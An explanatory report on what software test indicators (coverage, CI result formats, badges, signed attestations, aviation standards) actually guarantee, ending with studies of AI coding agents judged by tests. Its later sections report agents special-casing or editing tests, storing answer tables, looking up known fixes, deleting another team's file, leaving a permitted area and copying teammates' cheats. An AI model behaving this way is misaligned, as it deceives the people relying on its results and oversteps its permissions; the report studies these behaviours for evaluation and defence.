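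Branch coverage and an even stricter measure, based on the individual conditions inside each decision, did no better than statement coverage and ranked the sets in almost the same order. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore question an aviation standard that requires a similar measure for the most critical aircraft software, saying it may add expense without improving quality. Their criticism goes further than their evidence, because they studied random selections from ordinary test suites, whereas an aviation team has to write tests that satisfy the measure completely.

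The study has two other weaknesses. The researchers assumed that any mutant the full test suite missed was equivalent, and excluded it. This removed up to 35% of a program's mutants, including any real faults that the developers' tests were too weak to catch. The figures for HSQLDB, a database, also look odd, because its full test suite ran only 27% of the statements but killed 99.6% of the mutants. Tests can't kill a mutant in code they never run, so either nearly all the mutants were in that 27% or a measurement was wrong.

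### The reply about test suite size

In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue that comparing random test sets of equal size is misleading. Holmes was a co-author, so the reply partly revises his own earlier work.

Their main objection is that holding the number of tests fixed removes some of the benefit the researchers are trying to measure. A developer who wants higher coverage writes more tests, and those tests find more faults, so the larger number of tests is part of how coverage helps. Developers also don't aim for a particular number of tests, and they can combine ten tests into one or split one into ten without changing what they check.

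Chen and colleagues also identify a statistical problem in studies of whether random sets of tests find one particular fault. In their example, 23 of a program's 6,068 tests detect the fault. A random tenth of the tests misses all 23 with a probability of about 0.9^23, or 9%, so 91% of such sets find the fault. When almost every set succeeds, even a perfect predictor of success can correlate only modestly with it, at most 0.56 in this case. This criticism applies less to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who scored each set on thousands of mutants.

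The researchers then ran a more realistic comparison on 231 real faults from Java programs. For each fault, they went through the developers' tests in random order, kept a test only if it raised coverage, and stopped when no test could raise it further. They repeated this 100 times per fault and compared the results with the same number of tests chosen at random. The tests chosen for coverage were more likely to find the fault. They also did at least as well as the same number of tests chosen to kill mutants.

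Coverage stopped being useful sooner, though, because a fairly small set of tests can reach all the code that the full suite reaches. The best strategy was to choose tests by coverage until it stopped rising, then choose tests that killed more mutants. Test suites that the researchers reduced without losing coverage often could no longer find the fault, while those reduced without losing mutant kills usually still could. This supports Marick's advice not to delete a test just because it adds no coverage.

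Inozemtseva and Holmes's practical conclusion therefore holds up better than their title suggests. Coverage is a good guide to which test to add next, but high coverage doesn't show that the existing tests are thorough. blog.ploeh.dk's *100% coverage is not that trivial* (2025) complains that programmers often oversimplify the warning against coverage targets into the incorrect idea that coverage is useless.

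Both studies used tests that developers had already written, and neither examined what happens when developers try to meet a coverage target. A suite with 80% coverage may well find more faults than one with 60%, but a team won't necessarily find more faults if its manager tells it to get from 60% to 80%.

### How Google uses coverage

Google measures coverage automatically and shows the result to the author and reviewers of each change, but it doesn't require a company-wide minimum. Line numbers are green where tests ran the line and orange where they didn't.

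In February 2019, Google sent a survey to 3,000 randomly chosen people who had contributed code, and 512 replied. Of those, 45% found coverage useful often or very often when writing a change, and 40% did when reviewing one. Of the 286 people who added comments, 60% were generally positive about coverage and 16% were negative. People who like coverage may have been more willing to answer, and the survey measured only whether respondents found it useful.

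Arguelles and colleagues describe Google's general guideline, which calls 60% coverage "acceptable", 75% "commendable" and 90% "exemplary". They warn that no figure suits every product, because the right amount of testing depends on how important the code is, how often it changes and how long it will last. They say that chasing 100% creates a false sense of security and leaves the team with low-value tests to maintain, and that engineers may stop once they reach a target, even when more tests would be sensible. They still recommend blocking releases that fall short of a team's own coverage standard. They acknowledge that this can backfire, but don't explain how a team can enforce a number without creating pressure to reach it.

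### Why the changed lines matter more

Suppose a project has 100,000 lines and 80% coverage, and a developer adds 100 lines without testing any of them. Coverage for the whole project falls to 79.92%, which a badge would still round to 80%. Coverage of the changed lines is 0%, and the reviewer can see which lines need a test.

The project-wide figure can also fall when nothing has become worse. If a program has 100 lines and its tests run 80, deleting 20 unneeded lines that the tests run reduces coverage from 80% to 75%. Measuring only new or modified lines avoids this, and it doesn't hold developers responsible for old code that somebody else left untested. It also encourages them to write tests while they still remember how the code should behave, which is when tests are easiest to write. Arguelles and colleagues consider 90% a good minimum for each change and 99% a reasonable goal, although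 they think project-wide goals above 90% are usually not worthwhile.

Coverage percentages for individual changes can be misleading. In a two-line change, one untested line means 50% coverage. A small edit can also break code elsewhere that the percentage doesn't include. The list of untested lines is more useful, because a reviewer can decide that a log message doesn't need a test but a refund does.

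Google tested the effect of showing coverage during code review. For three months in 2019, it hid coverage on 29,149 randomly selected changes and compared them with about 28,600 others where it was visible. Showing coverage didn't detectably increase it during the review. There was little room for an increase, since the median change already had more than 90% coverage when the review began, and developers had been using these displays for years. But reviews were faster on the great majority of changes, where nobody opened the detailed coverage log. Reviewers spent a median of 584 seconds on these with coverage visible and 658 seconds without it.

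Google then built a tool that comments on untested lines that probably deserve a test. It looks for lines resembling code that is well tested elsewhere in the company or runs often in production. It rates how well code is tested by multiplying coverage by the mutation score, so code that tests run but don't check gets a low rating.

Without the tool's comments, reviewers and authors had improved the coverage of such lines 8% of the time. They did so 12% of the time when a comment received no feedback, and over 50% of the time when it received positive feedback. The last figure exaggerates the tool's effect, because positive feedback included clicking a button that asked the author to fix the problem. Since about 10% of comments received positive feedback and almost 90% received none, the overall rate with comments was probably around 16%, twice the rate without them. In one case, a reviewer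 used the tool to request a test, and the author found a bug while writing it.

### When AI writes the tests

Padding used to take at least some of a developer's time. An AI model can write hundreds of tests in minutes, and if it is told only to reach 90% coverage, `test_runs` meets that goal as well as `test_prices` does. A developer could instead give the model a list of mutants that the current tests miss and ask for tests that kill them. A test without assertions would rarely kill a mutant, and a separate program could check the new tests by running them on the original code and on each mutant.

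This still wouldn't catch a model that works out the expected results by reading faulty code. Suppose the delivery function had contained `>` instead of `>=` from the start. The model might write `assert delivery(50) == 5`, which passes. That test would also kill the mutant that changes `>` to `>=`, even though the mutant is the correct program. To avoid this, the developer has to give the model the shop's pricing rule as well as the code.

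## Which parts of these indicators were standardized?

Test programs and CI servers share formats for results, so a server can read a test report without any information about the project. The conditions for reporting a pass are much less standardized. For example, `test_runs` checks nothing and `test_prices` checks exact delivery charges, but both appear in the report as a name and a pass.

### Result formats

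The oldest shared format is the exit status, but only zero has a common meaning. Attested Delivery's *Production Readiness Attestation Gates* (2026), a draft guide to release checks, gives examples of how the other values differ. The security scanner Snyk returns 1 if it finds vulnerabilities and 2 if the scan itself fails. The load-testing tool k6 returns 99 if a system misses a performance threshold. pytest returns 2 if somebody interrupts the run. A program therefore can't interpret a 2 without identifying the tool that returned it.

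The Test Anything Protocol (TAP), which comes from the Perl language, gives each test its own line:

```
1..3
ok 1 - large order ships free
not ok 2 - order of exactly 50 ships free
ok 3 - refund # SKIP no test account
```

The first line is the plan, which gives the number of tests to expect. If the program crashes after the second test, a reader can see that the third is missing. If somebody had written a plan of eight in advance, readers could have seen that the release gate ran only six of its eight checks. TAP also lets a program count the tests it ran and print the plan last, but then readers can't tell from the plan that a test was forgotten.

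TAP spread as an informal convention long before it had a proper specification. Test Anything Protocol's *TAP History* dates it to 1988 and says that it had no standard at first, so two of Perl's own tools read slightly different dialects. The specification for version 14, Test Anything Protocol's *TAP14*, set out to document what widely used tools already did and to add only features that were already common. Node TAP's *Test Anything Protocol*, the documentation for a JavaScript version, still calls the format "loosely-specified".

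JUnit XML, which most CI services can read, is even less standardized. It began as the format of the reports that Ant, a Java build tool, wrote for JUnit tests. Developers of CI servers added support for it, and developers of test tools for other languages copied the layout. No official body defined it, and pytest has a setting for choosing between two variants. A report lists each test's name, running time and outcome, and usually separates a failure, where an assertion was false, from an error, where something else went wrong. It normally doesn't include the assertions that passed or the commit that was tested.

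The common coverage formats, Cobertura XML and LCOV, are also named after the tools that first wrote them. In an LCOV file, `DA:3,2` means that line 3 ran twice. If a developer excludes a line from the count, the file omits it, just as it omits blank lines and comments.

### GitHub's list of outcomes

A single company set the most influential status interface. GitHub's commit statuses have four states, and in 2018 it added a more detailed interface called checks. As the sample request in GitHub's *REST API endpoints for check runs* shows, a service attaches each check to one commit by its ID. A check is queued, in progress or completed, and a completed one has one of eight outcomes:

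| Outcome | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| `success` | The check passed |
| `failure` | The check failed |
| `neutral` | It finished without a verdict |
| `skipped` | It didn't run |
| `cancelled` | Somebody or something stopped it |
| `timed_out` | It took too long |
| `action_required` | A person has to do something first |
| `stale` | It stayed unfinished for so long that GitHub gave up on it |

Only GitHub can set `stale`. A service chooses among the other seven, and GitHub doesn't verify that choice any more than it verifies commit statuses. Older GitHub documentation omits `skipped` and includes `stale` only for newer versions of the product. A program written for the older list would need a rule for the new values, and the wrong rule can let untested code through, as GitHub's treatment of skipped jobs did.

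Other vocabularies don't match GitHub's. OpenTelemetry's *Test*, part of a shared standard for monitoring data, lists six states for a group of tests. These include `aborted`, which GitHub lacks, but not GitHub's `neutral`. A team copying results from GitHub to OpenTelemetry must choose how to record a neutral check, and two teams may choose differently.

Chromium's test result format has the most careful definitions, with comments on what each outcome implies. A failure suggests that the code is wrong, but the test may be wrong or flaky instead. A crash doesn't establish whether the code is wrong. Most formats don't define their outcomes this clearly, but even these definitions can't show whether a passing test was a good test.

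### A common look for badges

Early badges came in whatever style each service chose. Shields.io, an open-source project that began in 2013, gave them a common design, with a grey label on the left and a coloured message on the right. A service can supply the contents in a few fields:

```json
{
  "schemaVersion": 1,
  "label": "build",
  "message": "passing",
  "color": "brightgreen"
}
```

Shields.io draws whatever these fields contain. A maintainer can also type the same label, message and colour into an image URL, without running a build, and get an identical badge. A visitor would have to inspect the URL to tell the two apart. The design became popular without a standards body because it was free and looked tidy. It also made badges from careful and careless projects look equally official.

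### A signed record of a test run

A signed record can travel with the software, while badges and check marks stay on the website that displays them. in-toto, a framework for making such records, belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which looks after many open-source infrastructure projects. It has a formal specification, now at version 1.1, that precisely defines words such as "must" and "should". Its maintainers also vet a set of record types for common uses, although the project describes the framework as still under development.

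One of those types is for test results. The example below is for the shop's delivery function, with shortened fingerprints and without the two fields that identify the format and record type:

```json
{
  "subject": [{
    "name": "shop",
    "digest": {"gitCommit": "d20ace79"}
  }],
  "predicate": {
    "result": "PASSED",
    "configuration": [{
      "name": "pytest.ini",
      "digest": {"sha256": "9c1f44b0"}
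    }],
    "passedTests": ["test_runs"],
    "warnedTests": [],
    "failedTests": []
  }
}
```

A digest is a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so changing even one character produces a different one.

| Field | What a reader learns | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | Which exact version the result belongs to | Whether users received that version |
| `result` | `PASSED`, `WARNED` or `FAILED` | Which failures the team had exempted |
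| `configuration` | Which settings the run used | Any settings the list leaves out |
| `passedTests` | The names of the tests that passed | What those tests compared |
| `warnedTests` | The names of tests with a warning | What the warning was |
| `failedTests` | The names of the tests that failed | Why they failed |

The record type that in-toto lists for test results has an optional field for a link to the log, but no list for skipped tests and no field for the number of tests expected. It also has no field for the number of attempts, so a test that failed twice and then passed can look like one that passed the first time. autogov's *predicate* (2026), a software package that turns JUnit XML into these records, puts skipped tests under `warnedTests` and allows an empty `configuration` list. Both choices fit the format, but a reader of the signed record sees only a skipped test's name in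 the list of warnings, whereas JUnit XML marks the test as skipped.

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) explains that a valid signature shows that a particular signer produced the record and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the contents are true or complete. The envelope that holds the signature doesn't prevent deletion either, so a developer could run the tests five times, delete four signed failures and publish the signed pass.

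*SoK* (2024), a study of supply-chain security, also notes that in-toto itself has no way to connect a signing key with a person or organization, so teams often add Sigstore, which ties a short-lived key to an existing identity, such as one project's release workflow on GitHub. Sigstore can also record the signature in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. That log would expose the four deleted failures only if the developer had logged them too.

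The meaning of a signed pass also depends on the kind of check that produced it. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes signed reports on private source code, compares a proof checker with a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on many generated inputs. A proof checker can establish a theorem under stated assumptions, while a fuzzer can only show that it found no failure during a particular run. Both could record `PASSED` in the same `result` field.

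### Trusting someone else's verdict

Few users want to read a signed record for every test run, so SLSA, a standard for grading how well a project protects its software against tampering, has a summary record for the verdict. According to SLSA's *Verification summary*, this record lists the software, the verifier, the time, the policy, the result (`PASSED` or `FAILED`) and the software's SLSA level. Readers who trust the verifier don't need the underlying records, and the producer can keep them private. The summary format is recommended but not required. SLSA develops its specification through a public process with several stages, and SLSA (2025) released version 1.2 in November 2025.

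A guest post published by SLSA (2025) follows a real example through this chain. The software, Fritoto, is a working joke that certifies whether a program was built on a Friday. An experimental tool runs Fritoto's tests and ties the signed results to one commit. Before the build, a gate checks the records to confirm that dependencies are listed, the tests passed, and there are no exploitable vulnerabilities. A scan had found two known vulnerabilities, planted for the demonstration, but the project signed statements that neither could be exploited in Fritoto, so the gate let the build continue.

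Users then receive a summary marked `PASSED`, with build level 2. It comes from a second policy, whose listed checks cover where the program, its source code and its build tools came from, but not test results. The post says users can use the summary to check that every earlier verification took place, but they can infer that the tests passed only if they know that the workflow would have stopped otherwise. The summary in the post also omits the policy's address, which SLSA requires, and gives only its fingerprint, so a user who wants to know what `PASSED` covered has to find the policy some other way.

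SLSA has a stricter rule for missing information. The summary can list how many dependencies a program has at each level. An empty list means the program has no dependencies, while a missing list means the verifier makes no claim about them. autogov has a similar rule for its record of who may bypass a project's merge rules, where an empty list means "none" only if another field confirms that the list is complete. But autogov treats a code scan as successful if the report omits whether it finished. Both records are valid, but a reader of the scan record could mistake missing information for a pass.

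SLSA's build levels do have defined meanings, but they describe how hard it is to forge the record of how a program was built. Forgery is trivial at level 1, while at level 3, according to Attested Delivery, it would require exploiting a vulnerability beyond the abilities of most attackers. The levels don't measure test quality, so a program whose only test is `test_runs` can reach level 3. Coverage has no vetted in-toto record type, so a team that wants to sign a coverage percentage has to invent one.

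### The OpenSSF badge

The OpenSSF Best Practices Badge does set requirements for the tests themselves. It began with the response to Heartbleed, a bug discovered in 2014 in OpenSSL, the encryption library that protected much of the web. OpenSSL had very few maintainers, so the Linux Foundation started a programme to support similar projects. In 2016 the programme launched the badge for projects that follow good development practices. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) later took over the badge.

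The badge has three levels with increasingly strict testing criteria. The passing level requires an automated test suite and a policy of adding tests for major new features, but sets no minimum coverage. Silver requires 80% statement coverage (similar to line coverage) and new tests for at least half of the bugs fixed in the previous six months. Gold requires 90% statement coverage and 80% branch coverage. The coverage minimums apply only if an open-source tool can measure coverage in the project's language.

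A gold badge therefore has a more definite meaning than one that reads "coverage 90%", which might count only the files a team chose to include. But projects mostly assess themselves by filling in a web form. Software checks some answers and can override false ones, and the answers are public, so a sceptical user can follow the links and object. Nobody routinely runs a project's tests to confirm its coverage. Teams can also reach the thresholds with the padding described earlier, because `test_runs` counts as much toward gold as `test_prices`. The silver rule about fixed bugs is harder to satisfy with an empty test, since a reviewer can run the new test on the old code and see whether it fails.

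Heartbleed shows how little the coverage criteria can guarantee. The faulty code used a length supplied by the other computer without checking it against the amount of data that had arrived. OpenSSL's tests could have run every existing line without revealing that this check was missing.

### Aircraft software

DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, is stricter about both the tests and who judges them. RTCA, an American aviation standards organization, published it in 2011 with its European counterpart. The standard classifies software by the possible effects of its failure, from level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. Level C requires statement coverage. Level B also requires decision coverage, which means the tests must make every decision come out both true and false.

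Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage, in which tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the shop gave free delivery only to members who spend at least 50:

```python
if member and total >= 50:
    return 0
```

Three tests are enough: a member who spends 80, a non-member who spends 80, and a member who spends 20. The first two differ only in membership, and the first and third only in the total. These tests would still miss a change from `>=` to `>`, because none of them spends exactly 50.

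DO-178C deals with that gap by requiring developers to derive tests from the written requirements and include boundary values, so a requirement for free delivery from 50 upwards calls for a test at 50. They measure coverage afterwards, and if some code hasn't run, they must find out why. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the code may serve no purpose and have to be removed. Calling the function just to mark the line as covered wouldn't explain why the tests missed it, and a test without an expected result wouldn't verify a requirement. For level A, someone other than the developer has to check much of this work. Marick recommended a similar use of coverage, as a clue to what the testers forgot, but under DO-178C a regulator can refuse to approve the aircraft if nobody follows the clue up.

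With these two partial exceptions, software teams standardized the form of the indicators and left their meaning alone. The OpenSSF badge standardized the wording of its requirements but left most of the judging to the projects. DO-178C went further because a regulator can demand evidence and manufacturers can pay to produce it. Two programs can share a format once they agree on where to put a word, but a shared meaning requires somebody to compare the tests with the requirements for every product, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer maintainer.

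Outside assessment of aircraft software is also less independent than it sounds. In the United States, the regulator delegates much of the checking to the manufacturers' own engineers. Even honest assessors mostly compare the software with its requirements. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, a flight-control function was meeting its requirements when it repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to false readings from one sensor.

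## What happens when an AI agent is judged by tests?

Software teams have got by with uneven tests partly because few programmers try to get around them. Developers' mistakes are mostly accidental, so they aren't concentrated in the code the tests miss. An AI agent that keeps changing its code until the tests pass can end up with its mistakes concentrated there, whether or not it has anything like an intention to cheat.

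Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for getting a high score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. NIST, the US government's standards institute, links it to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. If exploiting a loophole also earns the reward, the training reinforces that behavior.

Reward hacking takes several forms in programming. An agent can special-case the visible tests by writing code that gives the expected answers for those inputs and few others. It can edit the tests or the program that runs them, or look up somebody else's solution. It can also build features that work alone but fail together, which may happen without any attempt to deceive.

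### Features that work only separately

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used 30 programming tasks designed to reveal this last problem. They ranged in size from a program for reading JSON, a common data format, to the core of an operating system. The researchers' own solutions took about 1,500 lines for the first and about 110,000 for the second. Each agent received a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests that it could run while it worked.

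A task had 59 visible tests on average, each checking one feature. Another 93 held-out tests, which the agent never saw, combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests checked separately whether it could join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test did all three in one query. The specification said that users would combine features in this way, and the researchers' solution passed every test, so the held-out tests were fair. Zhao and colleagues then calculated:

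```
gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate
```

The experiments used OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that was paired with models from several companies. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested. All the models scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but their scores varied more on the held-out tests. Models that did worse on MMLU, a general exam for AI models, had larger gaps between their visible and held-out scores, but the best ones had gaps too. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points with each of three strategies for improving its code.

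Larger tasks also had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by 27 or 28 points (the paper gives both figures) for every tenfold increase in code. No task under 10,000 lines had a gap above 21 points. Above 25,000 lines, the gap reached 100 points, so at least one program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation, because some large programs divide into independent parts.

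The researchers suggest that interactions between features multiply faster than the features do. Ten features form 45 pairs, while 100 form 4,950. But the long programs also had about nine times as much code as the short ones, with almost the same number of visible tests (54 on average, compared with 53). Some of the growth in the gap may therefore reflect thinner testing, and a team that wrote more tests for its larger programs might see the gap grow less.

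The most blatant case involved a compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run. Codex first wrote a real 7,900-line compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected the version with the best visible test score, so it chose the table over the working compiler.

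Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces couldn't share information. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that its joining code had added. Zhao and colleagues say this wasn't deliberate, but they still call the whole gap between visible and held-out results reward hacking. That is too broad, since a weak programmer trying hard would also have a gap.

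To see whether the agents lacked information or ability, the researchers added visible tests that combined features. The database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could make those features work together once the visible tests checked for it. The compiler's gap grew by 25 points, and the gap barely changed on several other tasks. Better visible tests can help, but not if the agent is unable to build the program.

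### Tests that no correct program can pass

One way to tell cheating from inability is to make honest success impossible. *ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 study of models that are now old, did this by changing tests to contradict the instructions. In the delivery example, the instructions might say that an order of 80 ships free while the test expects a charge of 5. The researchers told the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the instructions. Any agent that passed had therefore broken the instructions.

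GPT-5 passed 76% of these impossible tasks in one set based on real software projects, and 54% in another version of the set where the tests also contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short, self-contained puzzles with a single altered test.

On the puzzles, the rate of cheating depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the puzzles with contradictory tests under a looser prompt and on 1% under the strictest one. Under the strictest prompt, o3, another OpenAI model, still cheated on 33%. That prompt also helped much less on the real projects, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54%. Some of the high rates should be judged less harshly, because the loosest prompt told the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests. The model couldn't do both, though it could still have reported the conflict.

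Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that drop in performance. It worked well on models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, and less well on models that cheated in other ways.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found much lower rates with solvable problems. The study gave three coding agents 154 hard programming puzzles and tests they could read and edit. On the 145 clearly stated puzzles, Codex with GPT-5 special-cased the tests once, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 did so three times, and Google's Gemini CLI edited a test file once.

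The other nine puzzles had faulty tests. In one, a certain input had infinitely many correct answers, but the test accepted only one arbitrary pair of numbers. On these nine, Codex special-cased the tests four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Nine puzzles are too few for a reliable rate, but the contrast with the other 145 is hard to explain by chance. It suggests that these agents mostly cheated when an honest solution wouldn't pass.

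Claude Code also gave what the researchers call heuristic solutions to 20.7% of the clear puzzles. Such a solution might compute the answer correctly for small inputs and guess zero for large ones. Gabor and colleagues didn't count these as reward hacking. Counting them would have raised Claude Code's rate from about 2% to about 23%. Held-out tests didn't reliably separate heuristic solutions from legitimate ones either, because three heuristic solutions passed them, while a few legitimate programs failed one for being too slow or missing an unusual case.

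### Looking up the answer

Many tests of coding agents use real bugs from public projects. The developers have usually published the fixes, so an agent with internet access can find them. NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information that the test's designers didn't mean it to have.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how much retrieving known fixes matters on SWE-bench Pro, a widely used set of bugs that have already been fixed. Jain works for Cursor, which makes a coding tool and sells its own model, Composer. An automated reviewer read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful ones. Cursor then repeated the test without the project's history and with almost no internet access.

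| Model | Standard set-up | Strict set-up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, and OpenAI's models generally lost less than the newer Claude models did.

Agents evidently take shortcuts even on problems they could solve themselves. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes were retrieved fixes, it looked up the answer in about 55 of every 100 tasks. Without that help its score fell by only 14 points, so it could probably have solved about three quarters of those 55 tasks by itself.

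Cursor's own model came out worst, which makes its commercial interest less worrying here, but the company still has a reason to criticize public tests because it promotes a private one. The strict set-up may also have exaggerated the differences by removing legitimate help, such as online documentation. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which did not involve Cursor, supports the general finding. It found that on hard problems, leading models tended to obtain the answer instead of deriving it, and some continued after recognizing that they were in a test environment.

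A programmer who finds a published fix for a bug has done a good job, because writing a new one would waste time. When an agent does the same, it is a problem mainly for people who use its score to predict how well it will handle bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

### Current models

The newest broad comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in the same comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

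Small differences near the top of this ranking mean little. Each variant of a scenario ran five times, so a model that cheated in one of five runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24 scenarios, would score 0.8%. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between 4% and 60%, however, is far too large to come from chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

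The tracker covers more than code tests. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan counts that as cheating because the agent reached its goal by crossing a boundary.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes in more detail how one model, Beam, behaved on Gray Swan's benchmark. In 6 of 44 runs, Beam adopted a fix that passed the tests but made the software insecure. Another task was a security exercise in which Beam had to find hidden data without leaving a permitted area. Beam stayed inside the area in all five runs where it could succeed within the rules, but left it in four of the five where it could succeed only by leaving. A single rate for Beam would combine these two situations, and an employer would want to know about both.

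### Why the rates can't be compared

It is tempting to set GPT-5's 76% beside GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and conclude that OpenAI has nearly solved the problem. The studies measured different things:

| Source | What the figure measures | Could an agent succeed honestly? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Visible pass rate minus held-out pass rate | Yes |
| *ImpossibleBench* | Passes on tests that contradict the instructions | No |
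| Gabor and colleagues | Confirmed special-casing or test editing | Yes, on all but a few puzzles |
| Jain | Fall in score when the agent can't look up the fix | Yes |
| Gray Swan | Runs in which the agent crossed a line, in code or elsewhere | In some scenarios |

Reported cheating rates can differ a hundredfold even on a single benchmark. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares audits of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. One audit found cheating in 0.3% of all logs, and another found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. In the paper's own experiment with 22 models, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The audits covered different models and attempts, and a share of all logs will usually be lower than a share of passes because the logs include failures.

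Researchers also differ in what they count as cheating. *Incident-Arena* (2026) has an AI judge give each attempt a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 counts as an attempt to cheat and 0.85 as an exploit, and an exploit counts as successful only if the agent also passes. The same runs therefore produce three rates. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) counts only cheating it can prove, so its figures are minimums. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also presents its figures as minimums, because its automated monitor can miss cases.

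Violation rates depend on the tasks as much as on the definitions. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that violations generally became more common with successive models up to the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It warns against treating those rates as a fixed property of a model, because they also depend on the loopholes in each task.

### Fifty attempts at an impossible task

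Suppose a task is beyond an agent's ability, and that a wrong solution has a 2% chance of passing the tests. If the agent makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36%. The chance of at least one pass is the rest:

```
1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64
```

If tests pass 2% of wrong solutions, a developer who submits one wrong solution has a 2% chance of a false pass, which most teams could accept. An agent that submits 50 wrong solutions to the same tests has 50 chances of a false pass. To keep its overall risk at 2%, the tests would have to pass only about one wrong solution in 2,500.

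Allowing an agent more attempts can raise the share of passes that are false. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tasks, solves 900 at the first attempt and can't solve the other 100. With one attempt each, about two of the 100 pass anyway, so roughly two of the 902 passes are false. With up to 50 attempts, about 64 of the 100 pass, and one pass in 15 is false. Unlike rerunning a flaky test on the same code, retrying lets the agent submit different code each time, and the team sees only the version that passed.

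Real attempts aren't independent. An agent that misreads the task may repeat its mistake 50 times, in which case the risk stays near 2%. Feedback raises the risk. A failed test often prints the value it expected, as pytest did with 4 == 5, and the agent can make its next version produce that value without understanding why it is right. In *SpecBench*, further rounds of work didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew.

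Agents that share their work can also learn to cheat from one another, so a single false pass can give the rest of a team a method. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Of the agents told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work, though some may have taken the statement as permission. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was marked as rejected.

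Tests that were good enough for people can fail with agents because most teams wrote them to catch mistakes by a colleague who wanted the program to work and would submit it once or twice. A coverage figure or a long record of green builds shows how the tests performed under those conditions, but it is weak evidence of how they will perform when software generates hundreds of candidates and keeps the one with the best score.

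### How much of this is the agent's fault?

Weak tests are partly to blame. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three models were asked to look for ways to pass 1,860 tasks without solving them. They succeeded on 409, or 22%, without seeing the code that checked their work. Because the models were following instructions, this figure shows how weak the tests were, not how honest the agents were. An agent can also pass a weak test with an honest but mistaken solution, as people always have.

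User complaints suggest that gaming tests is a fairly small part of what goes wrong in practice. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests, compared with 1,566 in which an agent did more than the user wanted. But users can report only what they notice, and successful cheating is hard to notice because the work looks finished.

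The best current models have low exploit rates, and developers can lower them further by closing loopholes. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the environment cut exploits by 87.7% without reducing the share of tasks that agents completed. In the same study, models with almost no exploits on standard tasks had more on harder versions. A low rate may hold only while the agent can find an honest solution. This matters because people tend to give better models harder work.

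If a company ran 10,000 agent tasks a day, all as tempting to cheat on as Gray Swan's scenarios, a cheating rate of 0.8% would mean 80 cheated results a day. Most office work is less tempting, so the real number should be lower. Nobody could find those results by looking for red builds.

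## How accurate are agents when they report that a task is finished?

Someone who gives an agent an hour's work usually gets back a short message and has to decide from it whether to accept the work or check it. The message can be wrong even if the agent never games a test, because the agent may have misread the task or checked the wrong thing.

### Five ways to signal "done"

| Signal | Who issues it | What checks it by default |
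|---|---|---|
| A closing sentence, such as "The bug is fixed" | The agent | Nothing |
| A "task complete" command | The agent | Nothing, though a benchmark runs its own tests afterwards |
| A task state in a protocol | The server or agent doing the work | Rules about the order of states |
| A ticked list | The agent | Nothing |
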